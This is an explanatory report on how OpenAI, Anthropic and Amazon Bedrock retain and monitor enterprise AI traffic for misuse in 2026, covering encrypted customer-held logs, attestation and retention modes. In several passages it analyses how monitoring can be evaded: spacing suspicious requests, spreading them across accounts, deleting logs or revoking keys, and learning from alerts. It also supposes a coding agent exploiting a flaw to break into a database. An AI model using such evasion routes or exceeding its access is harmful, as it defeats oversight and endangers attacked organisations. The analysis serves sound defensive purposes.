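OpenAI already offers customer-managed keys for application state. According to its set-up instructions, the master key stays in the customer's account with a cloud provider. The customer creates a role there, which is a set of permissions, and OpenAI's software uses that role to access the key. The customer can make the stored data unreadable by cancelling the role. Until then, OpenAI's software can decrypt the data without the customer's approval each time. Private Safety Processing probably works in a similar way, because a dishonest customer could block any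 monitoring that needed their consent for every check.

OpenAI did not say in the August announcement where the reviewing software runs. If it runs on OpenAI's machines, the text leaves the customer's storage for each review and becomes readable at OpenAI again, if only briefly.

"The customer" here means whoever holds the account with OpenAI. If the software company behind the bank's coding agent adopted PSP, the records would go into that company's storage. The bank may have chosen the company because it promised to store no prompts, but the company would now hold up to 30 days of encrypted prompts. Convective points out that companies using PSP have to include these records in their own access controls and retention policies.

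### What PSP might miss

PSP can compare the text of two requests only if it has kept both. If the intruder using the bank developer's login asks three ordinary-looking questions over two weeks, and the classifier finds nothing odd in any of them, PSP would keep only those selected by the sampling rule. The chance of keeping at least two of the three would be about 3% if the rule sampled one request in ten (an invented figure), and 50% if it sampled one in two.

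The odds are better than this in practice. A classifier that only decides what to store can be far more sensitive than one that blocks answers, because a false alarm means a little extra storage for the customer rather than a refused request. OpenAI could tune it to keep any question about payment security. Coding agents also resend the conversation each round. In a session of 50 rounds, a one-in-ten sample would catch at least one round 99.5% of the time, and a record from late in the session would include much of what came before.

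Attacks spread over several customers' accounts are harder to detect. OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that single-request checks miss, but when customers store their own records, those records are kept separately, possibly under separate keys. The software would have to open and compare records from two companies, or rely on what OpenAI keeps in its index. An index of times, accounts and scores would be enough to keep a running total that catches repeated suspicious requests, but it would not show that two accounts were working on the same stolen file.

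A dishonest customer could also delete its records or cancel the encryption key. OpenAI's index would presumably show that a record was missing, which would be suspicious, but the text would be gone. Someone using a stolen API key would have a harder time doing this, because the key gives access to the model but not to the victim's storage.

### Sealed hardware and how to check it

Encrypting a stored record does not protect it while software is working on it. On an ordinary computer, the operating system and the machine's administrators can read any program's memory. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this by running the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that stays inside the chip. An administrator can still start or stop the program but, if the hardware works as designed, sees only encrypted data.

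The customer still needs to know which program is running there. The chip computes a hash of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer's computer hands over its decryption key only if the signature is valid and the hash matches the one it expects. This procedure is called remote attestation.

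Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the same order of events for a company that wants to protect its model as well as its users' data. The TEE can fetch the encrypted software and receive the key to the model only after both sides have proved what they are running. It then decrypts the model inside protected memory, and after that it can accept a user's prompt.

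Large models run on graphics processors, so the protection must cover them too. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system that does this on hardware anyone can buy. It attests both the Intel processor and the Nvidia H100 graphics chip and keeps tamper-proof records of the software in use. The test model, Llama-3 8B, is very small by current standards. Safety classifiers are often small too, so such a system may suit them before it suits the most capable models.

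OpenAI is interested in using sealed hardware for safety checks. Sai Deep Tetali leads the company's Private Stack team, which builds this kind of infrastructure. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access, and that they give stronger guarantees than policy alone. But OpenAI's August announcement of PSP did not mention sealed hardware, and customers should not assume that the reviewing software runs in it unless OpenAI shows them the attestation.

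### Staff who cannot read and software that can

OpenAI promises that its personnel have no access to the content, even when the system flags it. The promise cannot cover OpenAI's software, because a classifier has to read a request to score it. Keeping the promise therefore depends on what the software passes on to people.

A signal consisting of a category and a severity can carry very little information. With a hypothetical 20 categories and five levels of severity, an alert could take 100 values and carry at most about 6.6 bits. A page of English has around 3,000 characters, with roughly one bit of information per character, so it would take about 450 alerts to convey one page. Any short list of labels would give a similar result, so OpenAI's staff could not reconstruct a bank's source code from its alerts.

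OpenAI could still learn a particular fact by choosing categories designed to reveal it. For example, if one category covered requests that mention a planned merger, a single alert would reveal a merger. There is no sign that OpenAI has done anything like this, and customers who receive the full alerts would probably notice. But the system's privacy depends on who writes the list of categories, which is currently OpenAI.

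OpenAI also needs to change the software often, because attackers change their methods. An update might add a category, or it might copy whole prompts into the signal, by mistake or because a court ordered it. A court has already ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, in the New York Times copyright case. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems of this approach.

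Attestation alone does not solve the problem of software updates. Security fixes would be delayed if customers had to approve every new hash. But if their computers accepted anything OpenAI had signed, attestation would prove only that OpenAI had approved the software, which is not in doubt. Customers also cannot learn much from a hash if they have never seen the program it identifies.

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a compromise for a system that summarises users' messages on sealed hardware. Before a phone connects, it checks the hash of the server's software against a ledger of approved versions that Cloudflare maintains. Meta can still release a bad version, but it cannot give one user a special version without leaving a record in the ledger. According to NCC Group (2025), a security firm that Meta hired to examine the system, Cloudflare's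 logs also include hashes of the prompts that Meta gives the model. Logging prompt hashes would be useful for safety monitoring, because OpenAI has good reason to keep its classifiers' instructions secret from attackers. It could publish only the hashes and let an auditor read the instructions.

### Outside criticism and the lack of a comparable audit

Independent analysts have mostly accepted that PSP could work but doubted that customers could verify it. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research calls the architecture entirely feasible because security teams have worked with derived signals for a generation. He considers verification the difficult part.

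Gogia also criticizes zero retention for moving the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. Gogia notes that PSP's alerts are not a forensic record for the business, and OpenAI has not claimed that they are. If a bank that keeps no logs of its own received an alert that somebody had used its account for hacking, it would have little evidence to help it find out who. PSP therefore gives customers a reason to start keeping the kind of log they did not want OpenAI to have.

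Apeksha Kaushik of the research firm Gartner is more positive, and told CBINEWS that designs like this could make it easier for banks and hospitals to adopt AI. Kaushik added that whether the designs satisfy the GDPR or American health-privacy law depends on the implementation, and advised companies to consult their lawyers.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its data-controls page now refers customers to one. Outsiders can use a white paper to criticise the design, but they can't use it to confirm that the software in use matches that design. OpenAI cited no outside audit when it announced PSP. Meta, by contrast, had NCC Group assess the security and privacy of its WhatsApp system, starting in January 2025, and the resulting report runs to 76 pages.

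Such reviews find real problems. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate review of Meta's system in which the security firm Trail of Bits found that a malicious server could give each user a different encryption key and so work out who had sent a request. The technical standard Meta was using required a defence against this, but Meta had left it out. The essay cites this omission as a reason for less confidence in the more difficult parts of the design. PSP is a different system and may not share the flaw, but a review of its code and key handling would be much better evidence than OpenAI's own description.

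### What customers could get in December 2026

At the start of December, OpenAI still applied the 30-day default to API customers without an exemption and still required approval for Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR. It was rolling out ZDR with PSP in phases to customers who could set up their own storage and meet its technical requirements. Under its published terms, OpenAI could also impose Private Retention and Safety Retention, model by model, on customers who had an exemption.

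OpenAI had also started running the models themselves on sealed hardware. On November 25, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot of Private Inference with a small group of customers. Prompts and responses stay encrypted while the system processes them in attested, isolated hardware, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI had presented Private Inference on September 29 as part of a set of privacy features called Private Intelligence.

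Private Inference would address a weakness in PSP. PSP encrypts the records it stores, but every prompt first passes through the machines that run the model. On ordinary hardware, an administrator with enough access could read it there, whatever the retention setting. Sealed hardware should prevent this. OpenAI would then have to run its safety classifiers inside the same protected environment, and customers would need some way to find out what those classifiers report.

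## Anthropic: required retention for its strongest models and the move to customer-held logs

In June 2026, Anthropic released its strongest models on the condition that every prompt and answer be kept for 30 days, including those of customers with zero data retention. Many regulated companies found this hard to accept. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers hold the logs while software checks the logs for misuse. The customer also investigates whatever the software finds. This arrangement suits a customer such as a bank when someone has stolen its key, but it is much less reassuring when the customer is the attacker.

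### The ordinary commercial terms

Anthropic's standard retention period for business use of its API is 30 days. Conversations in the Team and Enterprise versions of the Claude app stay until a user deletes them, and Anthropic may then take up to 30 days to remove them from its servers. Anthropic's developer documentation is slightly inconsistent about the API. It describes prompts and outputs as "not retained by default" outside its strongest models, but also labels a 30-day setting "Standard data retention". For a business without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, the safer assumption is 30 days unless its contract has more favorable terms.

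Anthropic is the data processor for its own API, and its DPA covers matters such as data breach notices. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud host is the processor and its terms apply instead.

Customers must request ZDR from Anthropic's sales team, which arranges it separately for each organisation on Anthropic's platform, even when one company has several. ZDR is limited to eligible APIs, products that use a business's API key, and Claude Code on Enterprise plans. It doesn't cover the Enterprise plan's ordinary chat window, so a bank's lawyer who pastes a contract there isn't protected by ZDR, even if the bank's programmers have it for their own work.

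Some records last much longer than 30 days. Anthropic's Compliance API lets a company retrieve records of how its employees use Claude, and its activity feed goes back six years. Transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' machines also stay available for six years, unless the company has set a shorter period or the session is under zero data retention (ZDR).

Flagged content is the main exception to ZDR. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat or session, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for a violation for up to seven years, whatever the customer's agreement. Anthropic's help page on ZDR agreements says the company also keeps classifier results for customers with these agreements to enforce its Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. For example, if a bank's security team asked Claude for a fake phishing email for staff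 training and a classifier mistook it for fraud, Anthropic could keep the email for up to two years, even after deleting everything else the team sent that day.

### The 30-day rule of June 2026

The change came with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly against cyber and biological misuse, and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic calls models of this strength Covered Models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, they are substantially more capable than earlier models in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and more dangerous if misused. By late November, the Covered Models were the Fable and Mythos versions of 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Customers with ZDR could keep using other Claude models as before.

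The rule applies wherever customers use these models, including through cloud hosts. If an organisation with ZDR sends a request to Fable 5 on Anthropic's API, it gets an error with instructions to turn on data retention. An administrator can do this for one workspace, a subdivision of the account, and leave ZDR on in the others. A software company could use Fable for public code in one workspace and an older model for its clients' code in another. But its programmers would have to use the right workspace's key every time, and a client such as the bank could not tell from the answers which workspace they came from.

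Anthropic said it required retention because it needed to correlate requests. Besides best-of-N jailbreaking, it cited state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples. It also promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything other than safety.

This reason alone does not explain why the rule should cover large banks, which are far less likely than anonymous accounts to be planning an attack. The risk of stolen credentials explains it better. Anthropic said in September that some of the misuse it had seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers. Exempting trusted companies would have made their keys more valuable to thieves, who would have known that nobody was keeping records of how the keys were used.

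By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag. This wording also allows for reviews without a flag, but Anthropic does not list other grounds alongside that example. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot suppress or alter. Anthropic also offers eligible organisations customer-managed keys and "access transparency" logs. A customer without those logs presumably has to trust Anthropic's account of who has read its conversations.

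Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it, a safety investigation is under way or the law requires the company to keep it. At launch, it promised deletion "in almost all cases". In *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a discussion thread started by the user lebovic, one commenter took "almost" to mean that Anthropic could keep data as long as it liked. That overstates Anthropic's discretion over flagged content, which has a two-year limit, but a legal hold has no fixed end. The commenter also noted that "all traffic" from a coding agent can include a company's entire codebase.

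In June, Anthropic's help page on the rule, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, linked to a technical white paper on the security and privacy design of retention and review. The paper covered threats to the stored data and the controls against them. Anthropic still referred readers to the paper in July, but had removed the reference from the help page by October.

### How customers reacted

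Anthropic withdrew both models on the evening of June 12, citing the US government as the cause, and restored Fable 5 on July 1. The retention rule had not changed, and *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (Lutkus, 2026) warned those professions that it still applied.

*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the technology advisory firm Forrester, pointed out that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated, for any traffic to the new models. Customers could avoid this only by using a different model. The security consultancy Securosis objected to the effect on Amazon, whose customers at first could use the models only if they agreed to share their prompts with Anthropic.

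CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that financial institutions, healthcare providers and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models, partly because storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. That reason is wrong as a general statement, because the GDPR concerns personal data and allows companies to store it under certain conditions. Even so, a bank might have been unable to use the models if it had promised its clients that no supplier would keep their data.

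Not everyone objected, and Anthropic's June help page included praise from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. Stripe's security chief commended Anthropic for being open about how it handled and retained data. In September, Stripe welcomed EFS because it let the company use Covered Models while keeping the logs in its own Amazon account. Stripe evidently accepted logging but preferred to hold the logs itself.

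Anthropic had expected the retention rule to be unpopular, according to Axios's reporting on its August risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's admission in the same report that classifiers for biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. This is an argument for keeping text, because a company can run the missing classifiers later only if it has stored the exchanges.

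These reports do not show how many companies refused the models or how much business Anthropic lost. Anthropic's own actions are better evidence that the problem was serious. It acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models with data retention, and it announced an alternative 12 weeks after the rule took effect. One firm that welcomed the alternative said it could now use AI in sensitive parts of its business where it could not before, which suggests that the rule had restricted its use of Claude without ending it.

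### How EFS works

Anthropic announced EFS on September 1, together with Fable 5.1 (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). It had consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

Suppose the bank has its own account with Anthropic and uses EFS with customer-held storage and keys. A programmer sends a prompt, live classifiers score it and Claude answers. The prompt and answer then go to the bank's cloud storage, where they stay encrypted under the bank's key. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.

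Automated systems then scan a rolling window of recent traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. They can also detect an agent that goes beyond what its user intended, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database. When they find something, they create a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The bank can fetch the alert from storage or through an API and feed it into the software it already uses to collect security alerts. The bank's security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

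In September, Anthropic presented three parts of EFS as separate options:

- With customer-owned storage, the logs go into the customer's cloud account. Otherwise they stay with Anthropic or the cloud host.
- With customer-managed keys, the customer can make the logs unreadable by withdrawing the key.
- With fully automated review, no Anthropic employee reads the content. A customer that leaves this off presumably remains subject to the June rules, under which approved staff can read flagged conversations.

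A supplier that says "we use EFS" might therefore have switched on only one of these options. Pogorelec describes the November version as a package in which nobody at Anthropic or the cloud host can review the content, so Anthropic may have since combined the options. A customer should still ask its supplier which options it uses.

The monitoring software needs some form of access to the customer's key. On Bedrock and on the Google-managed service, the cloud host runs the software and the data stays in its environment. Anthropic gave less detail about its own platform, but it warned customers that their cloud provider would bill them for reads, writes and "data egress" (data leaving the provider's network). An egress charge would make sense if Anthropic's software fetched the text from the customer's storage and read it elsewhere. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*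 also found technical details scarce when the two companies announced their systems.

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, and the storage should cost very little. A million tokens of English is roughly four megabytes of text, and sending that much to Fable 5.1 costs $10 at the base price. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month and transferring data out costs ten cents per gigabyte, keeping the text for a month and transferring it out 30 times would cost just over one cent. Companies will probably spend far more on the staff who read the Safety Cases.

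In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, approves of this division of work, in which the bank keeps custody of its data and Anthropic runs the detection. Anthropic claimed that EFS gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". This overstates the privacy because, as The Stack noted, EFS still requires customers to store data that the monitoring systems can read. An attacker who gets into the bank's cloud account could find a month of prompts that would not have been there before.

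### Temporary ZDR and the November beta

EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1, and later on 5.2, but not on Mythos. The offer covers a customer's "own internal business applications". If a bank buys its coding agent from a software company, the software company is selling a product, so it would need separate terms with Anthropic before it could pass ZDR on to the bank. Anthropic allows this for certain products.

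Temporary ZDR changes only how Anthropic stores data and reviews stored data. The Usage Policy, live classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, and Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse. On Bedrock, eligible customers have ZDR through December 31, 2026, after which AWS will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

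The temporary arrangement is in tension with Anthropic's case for retention. Anthropic agreed to give up correlating stored requests for at least 12 weeks for some of its largest customers, on its strongest generally available models. It may have judged that a short gap at well-known companies carried little risk. It may also have worried about losing them to OpenAI, which had previewed PSP less than two weeks earlier. Either way, it accepted some loss of detection to keep these customers.

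Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23. The beta covers Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Claude on Google Cloud, and customers can keep their logs in Amazon's or Google's storage. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come. Companies can apply through Anthropic's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, but completing it does not guarantee access. In late November, the default minimum retention period was still 30 days for every Covered Model, so CX Today's headline that Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement was wrong for most customers.

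| Arrangement in early December 2026 | Where the text stays after the answer | Who on the provider's side may read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other Claude models with ZDR | Nowhere | Software, while it handles the request |
| Covered Model, default terms | With Anthropic or the cloud host, for at least 30 days | Software, and approved staff in some cases |
| Fable with temporary ZDR | Nowhere | Software, while it handles the request |
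| Covered Model with EFS, all options on | In the customer's cloud account | Software |

The table leaves out flagged content, which Anthropic may keep for up to two years under ZDR. It is less clear how this exception works under EFS, and the answer matters a good deal if the customer is dishonest.

### An honest customer with a stolen key

Suppose a thief steals a bank's API key and uses Claude to attack a hospital. The bank has turned on all the EFS options, so the thief's prompts go into the bank's storage along with its programmers' prompts. The monitoring software checks for stolen credentials and has a fair chance of detecting that the bank's account is being used to probe a hospital's network. If it does, it creates a Safety Case. The bank's security team then opens the transcripts, cancels the key and finds the hospital's name.

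This is a clear improvement on ordinary ZDR, under which the bank might have learned of the theft only from its monthly bill. It may also be better than review by Anthropic's staff in one respect, because the bank can ask its programmers whether they sent the requests. An outside reviewer might wonder whether the bank had hired someone to test the hospital's security.

Anthropic can still act without seeing the stored text. In August 2025, it described how a classifier result can lead it to add instructions that steer Claude's answer, stop the answer or take action against the account. Its strongest models also have live cyber safeguards that block some requests. Anthropic presumably still has the metadata, which is often enough to spot a stolen key.

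But Anthropic's staff would not learn the hospital's name from the logs. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic warned the victims itself because its investigators had the transcripts. With EFS, the hospital would depend on the bank for a warning. Anthropic mentioned no duty to warn victims when it announced EFS, and the bank's lawyers might advise it to say as little as possible.

As with PSP, a thief with keys from several companies is harder to catch because each company keeps its records separately. Anthropic wants to correlate data "across time and accounts", but did not say in its announcement whether the software compares text from different customers. Doing so would help find the thief, but it would also mean that one program reads the confidential material of several competing banks, which they might not like.

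Safety Cases are available through an API, so the bank should check that the stolen key cannot retrieve them. A thief who could read the alerts would know when to stop. If the account belongs to the bank's software supplier, the logs and alerts go to the supplier, which could delay the bank's response. Anthropic recommends that companies give their users IDs, and companies can choose whether to send those IDs, in scrambled form, with each request. A supplier that sends them should find it easier to tell which client's login the thief has used.

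### A customer that receives its own alerts

Suppose instead that the account belongs to a software consulting company that also steals data. The company obtains EFS and turns on every option. The monitoring software works as well as it did for the bank and creates an accurate Safety Case, but the Safety Case goes to the people who planned the theft.

The customer can reply that the activity was an authorised security test. Suppose half of such Safety Cases are false alarms, and that honest customers give this explanation 80% of the time, while thieves always give it. By Bayes' rule, the reply raises the probability that the customer is a thief from 50% to about 56%. A written explanation therefore barely helps distinguish thieves from honest customers. Anthropic would do better to ask such a customer for something a thief can't easily produce, such as confirmation from the company whose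 systems the customer says it tested.

Anthropic already checks some customers in advance through its Cyber Verification Program, which gives verified security professionals fewer interruptions on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. If a company claims to attack systems professionally but has never applied to the programme, that is a reason to question its claim.

The alerts could also teach the thieves how to avoid detection. If a Safety Case appears after they ask one question about security logs and another about remote access, they can wait longer between the next two questions or send them from different accounts. Under Anthropic's ordinary rules, an attacker may learn only that the account no longer works.

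As under PSP, the thieves could also delete the logs or withdraw the encryption key. Anthropic could then cut off the account, but in September it did not say how long it would let a customer's logs stay unreadable before doing so.

PSP gives OpenAI a firmer basis for enforcement, because OpenAI receives its own signal of each finding. Anthropic emphasised that its flags go directly to the customer. Abdullahi's account of customers reporting back suggests that Anthropic at least knows when a Safety Case exists, so it could count how many each customer has had. But the September announcement contains no deadline for a reply and no consequence for not replying. Anthropic also did not explain whether it can demand the transcripts from a customer it does not believe.

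Anthropic may have another way to get them. Its general terms let it keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, even under ZDR. If that exception also applies under EFS, Anthropic could keep its own copy of the session when a live classifier flags one of the thieves' requests. This seems to conflict with Pogorelec's report that Anthropic keeps no copies after the transfer. The exception may cover what live classifiers catch before the transfer, with Anthropic giving up only the text behind patterns found later.

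Anthropic's investigators would also find it harder to follow up an outside lead, such as a sample of malicious code, because they could not search the thieves' storage themselves. Anthropic's monitoring software already reads the logs there, so it might be able to search them and report a match without showing anyone the text. Such a search would recover much of what investigators lose by giving up their own copy, but Anthropic has not said whether customers' terms would allow it.

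Even an honest company can be a poor judge of its own conduct. If a bank's coding agent broke into a supplier's computers, the bank's security team would receive the Safety Case and would probably fix the agent. To avoid a lawsuit, the bank might then tell Anthropic that the alert was a false alarm. This may be a more common problem than the fake consultancy, because Anthropic screens its EFS customers for eligibility but can't screen out companies that would hide an embarrassing incident. In the most serious cases, an outside reviewer, bound to secrecy and acceptable to both Anthropic and the customer, could read the transcripts.

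For now, the screening probably keeps most criminals out. Anthropic designed EFS with well-known banks and public companies, and a newly registered consultancy would struggle to pass as one. But Anthropic wants to make EFS broadly available, and as it admits more customers, it will have to rely more on alerts that go to customers it hardly knows.

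## Amazon Bedrock: from sharing logs with the model developer to review by Amazon

A bank that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock has its contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which affects who may read its prompts. Since September 1, 2026, AWS has kept the logs of Anthropic's strongest models on Bedrock, and AWS staff may review them. For the 12 weeks before that, customers could use those models only if they agreed to share their logs with Anthropic. Some older AWS pages still describe the earlier arrangement, so they are out of date about who can read customers' prompts.

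### The promise that attracted regulated customers

On Bedrock, model developers cannot access the accounts where AWS runs their models. As of April 2026, AWS told customers that Bedrock did not store their prompts or outputs, and that its abuse detection was automated, with no human access. AWS calls its security design "zero operator access", meaning its operators cannot see customers' content during normal operation.

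The bank could therefore use Claude without adding Anthropic to the list of companies that handled its data. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, Bedrock passed companies' legal reviews and security questionnaires because of this guarantee.

The contract was less strict than the promise. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared two versions of the AWS Service Terms from June 2026. Under the older version, dated June 1, Bedrock could store inputs and outputs from any model for up to 30 days to detect abuse, but the only text staff could review was apparent child sexual abuse material.

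### The launch of Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 became available on Bedrock on June 9. Before using it, customers had to send AWS a command setting their data retention mode to `provider_data_share`, the only mode allowed for the model. In its launch post, AWS said that Anthropic required 30 days of retention and human review. It also warned customers who opted in that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

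AWS changed its Service Terms the same day. By opting in, a customer now instructed AWS to transfer the customer's content and associated metadata to Anthropic, which would process them under Anthropic's own data processing agreement. The new terms also limited storage for abuse detection to named models, but let AWS review text from those models whenever it detected a potential violation.

The companies gave conflicting accounts of where the text would be. A shorter launch notice from AWS (2026) advertised that Bedrock keeps customers' data within AWS. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, reported that Anthropic's help page also placed the retained Bedrock data in the customer's AWS environment. He suggested that both accounts could be true if AWS stored the text and Anthropic's classifiers and approved reviewers read it there. Neither company had confirmed this in writing.

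Anthropic's new access mattered more to the bank than the storage location. Farris argued that Anthropic had become a subprocessor, so customers would have to amend contracts and reconsider their legal basis for every workload they sent to the model. Farris also worried about the CLOUD Act, under which American authorities can demand data that American companies hold abroad. AWS, as an American company, could already receive such demands, but now Anthropic could too.

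Farris's main complaint was that Bedrock had been valuable as a neutral party between customers and model developers, and that AWS had given this up without warning. The launch post included the command for turning sharing on, but AWS published the policy companies could use to block it only later, in its documentation. Meanwhile, anyone with a suitable access key could switch a whole account to sharing with one command. AWS also recorded activity on its newer Bedrock interface under a different label from the one customers' security tools already monitored, so a security team might not have noticed the change.

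InfoQ collected replies from Reddit. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic kept the data to detect misuse, not to train its next model, but this doesn't help a company whose contracts forbid any sharing. A German user called the requirement a "deal breaker". Another user, who handled health data, had a contract with AWS, but not with Anthropic, of the kind American health-privacy law requires. InfoQ also noted that Anthropic had imposed the rule on every platform, which is a fair defence of AWS over the rule, but not over the lack of warning.

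An account that kept its default settings could not use Fable 5, so it sent Anthropic nothing. The Japanese IT company Classmethod ran into this restriction on July 1, when Fable 5 returned after the government-ordered suspension. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that one request failed with the message "data retention mode 'default' is not available for this model". Farris therefore overstated the change in writing that customers no longer got protection from model developers by default. Farris's point about how many people inside a company could change the data retention mode was better supported.

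### When the sharing requirement ended

The best evidence for the date is AWS's Service Terms. ConductAtlas compared two versions and found that the clause on transferring content to Anthropic was still in the August 20 version but not in the September 1 version.

Also on September 1, AWS launched Fable 5.1 with a new mode, `aws_review`, in which Amazon's own personnel do the human review. Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes a tester's account that had been set to `provider_data_share` since June 9, which the tester switched to `aws_review` on September 1.

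Other AWS pages are less helpful. AWS's *PutAccountDataRetention*, a reference page for programmers, doesn't include `aws_review` in its list of valid modes, so it almost certainly describes the earlier system. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* doesn't mention the change in its entries through August 24. That would fit a change in September, but the page doesn't mention the June launch of retention modes either, so the missing entry proves little.

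AWS now says it does not share content with model providers "today", which leaves open whether Anthropic received any text from Bedrock between June and August. Customers who used Fable 5 in that period had agreed to let Anthropic receive their text. If it received any, it should have deleted most of it by the end of September, but its general terms let it keep flagged content for up to two years. A bank that used the model over the summer should ask both companies whether its text was shared and whether Anthropic still has any of it.

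Customers who set `provider_data_share` in June can leave it on, and AWS treats their content the same way as under `aws_review`. AWS still recommends switching. If AWS resumed sharing, customers who kept the old setting would already have agreed to sharing in their settings, even if not in the current contract.

### Who may read the logs now

For Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS keeps all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. Its software checks them after the model has answered, and its staff may read some of them. Anthropic does not receive the content.

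AWS's pages differ on how much its staff may read. Its abuse detection page limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, but its data retention page, which was updated more recently, says AWS may review data "on any request". The Service Terms support the narrower reading, since they allow review if AWS detects a potential violation, and "on any request" may mean only that any request could be flagged. A bank with very sensitive material should get AWS to confirm that it reviews only flagged traffic.

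The arrangement restores much of what Bedrock customers lost in June, but it makes misuse somewhat harder to detect. Amazon is now responsible for connecting suspicious requests over time on Bedrock, and it can compare only the requests that pass through its own service. If an attacker asked about a company's software weakness on Bedrock and about remote access through Anthropic's own API, Amazon and Anthropic would each hold half the evidence. The two could still exchange warnings or scores, but they could not compare the text of the requests.

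When AWS suspects a violation, it may email the customer to ask about its use of Bedrock. If the customer doesn't reply, AWS may suspend its access to a model or to the whole service. This is stricter than Anthropic's September announcement of EFS, which set no consequence for failing to reply. The email goes to the address on the AWS account. If the account belongs to the software company that sold the bank its coding agent, and that company misses the email, the bank's programmers could lose access to the agent.

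A customer also has to check where AWS stores the text. AWS divides its data centres into geographic Regions, and Bedrock can route a request to a different Region from the one the customer sent it to. AWS then keeps the log in the Region that processed the request. At launch, customers could reach Fable 5.1 only through American or worldwide routing, so a European bank that chose the worldwide route might have had its prompts stored on another continent.

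### How Bedrock decides what to keep

Bedrock has four retention modes, which AWS ranks from the least permissive to the most:

| Mode | What the customer permits |
| --- | --- |
| `none` | No storage of prompts or outputs |
| `default` | Storage by AWS if the model's policy requires it |
| `aws_review` | Storage, and review by AWS staff if the model's developer requires it |
| `provider_data_share` | Formerly sharing with the developer, now the same as `aws_review` |

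A customer can set a mode for an account or for a project within the account. A fifth value, `inherit`, means that the customer has made no choice at that level.

For each request, Bedrock finds the effective mode by checking the project, then the account, then the model's default, and taking the first value that isn't `inherit`. If that mode ranks below the lowest one the model accepts, Bedrock refuses the request. Otherwise it answers, and AWS keeps only what the model requires, even if the customer has permitted more.

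Suppose the bank has set its account to `none`, and a programmer calls Fable 5 from a project set to `inherit`. The project takes the account's setting, `none`. Fable 5 requires at least `aws_review`, so the programmer gets an error.

Suppose the programmer uses a project set to `aws_review` to call Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. AWS keeps nothing because Opus 4.8 accepts `none`, even though the project's setting would allow AWS to keep the text and have its staff read it. If the programmer sends the same prompt to Fable 5 from the same project, AWS may keep it for 30 days.

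The June version of AWS's retention page differed on Opus 4.8. It listed `default` as the model's lowest mode and said that AWS retained the data. But it also said that Opus 4.8's answers were not retained when the model stood in for Fable 5. The current version removes this inconsistency.

Those substitute answers matter for detecting misuse because Fable 5 passes some harmful questions about hacking or biology to Opus 4.8. In June, AWS applied Opus 4.8's retention rules to the substitute answer. If it still does, a reviewer could presumably read the suspicious question but not the reply, and so couldn't tell how much help the customer got.

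The modes also affect application state. In Bedrock's version of the Responses interface, AWS stores responses by default. Setting `store=false` turns this off, but AWS may still keep a copy that the customer can't retrieve, for use in safety review. In `none` mode, Bedrock rejects any request to store a response and disables background jobs.

### Blocking retention across a whole company

Even if the bank sets its account to `none`, a programmer with enough permissions could create a project, set it to `aws_review` and start using Fable 5. AWS would then keep the prompts, because Bedrock checks the project's setting first.

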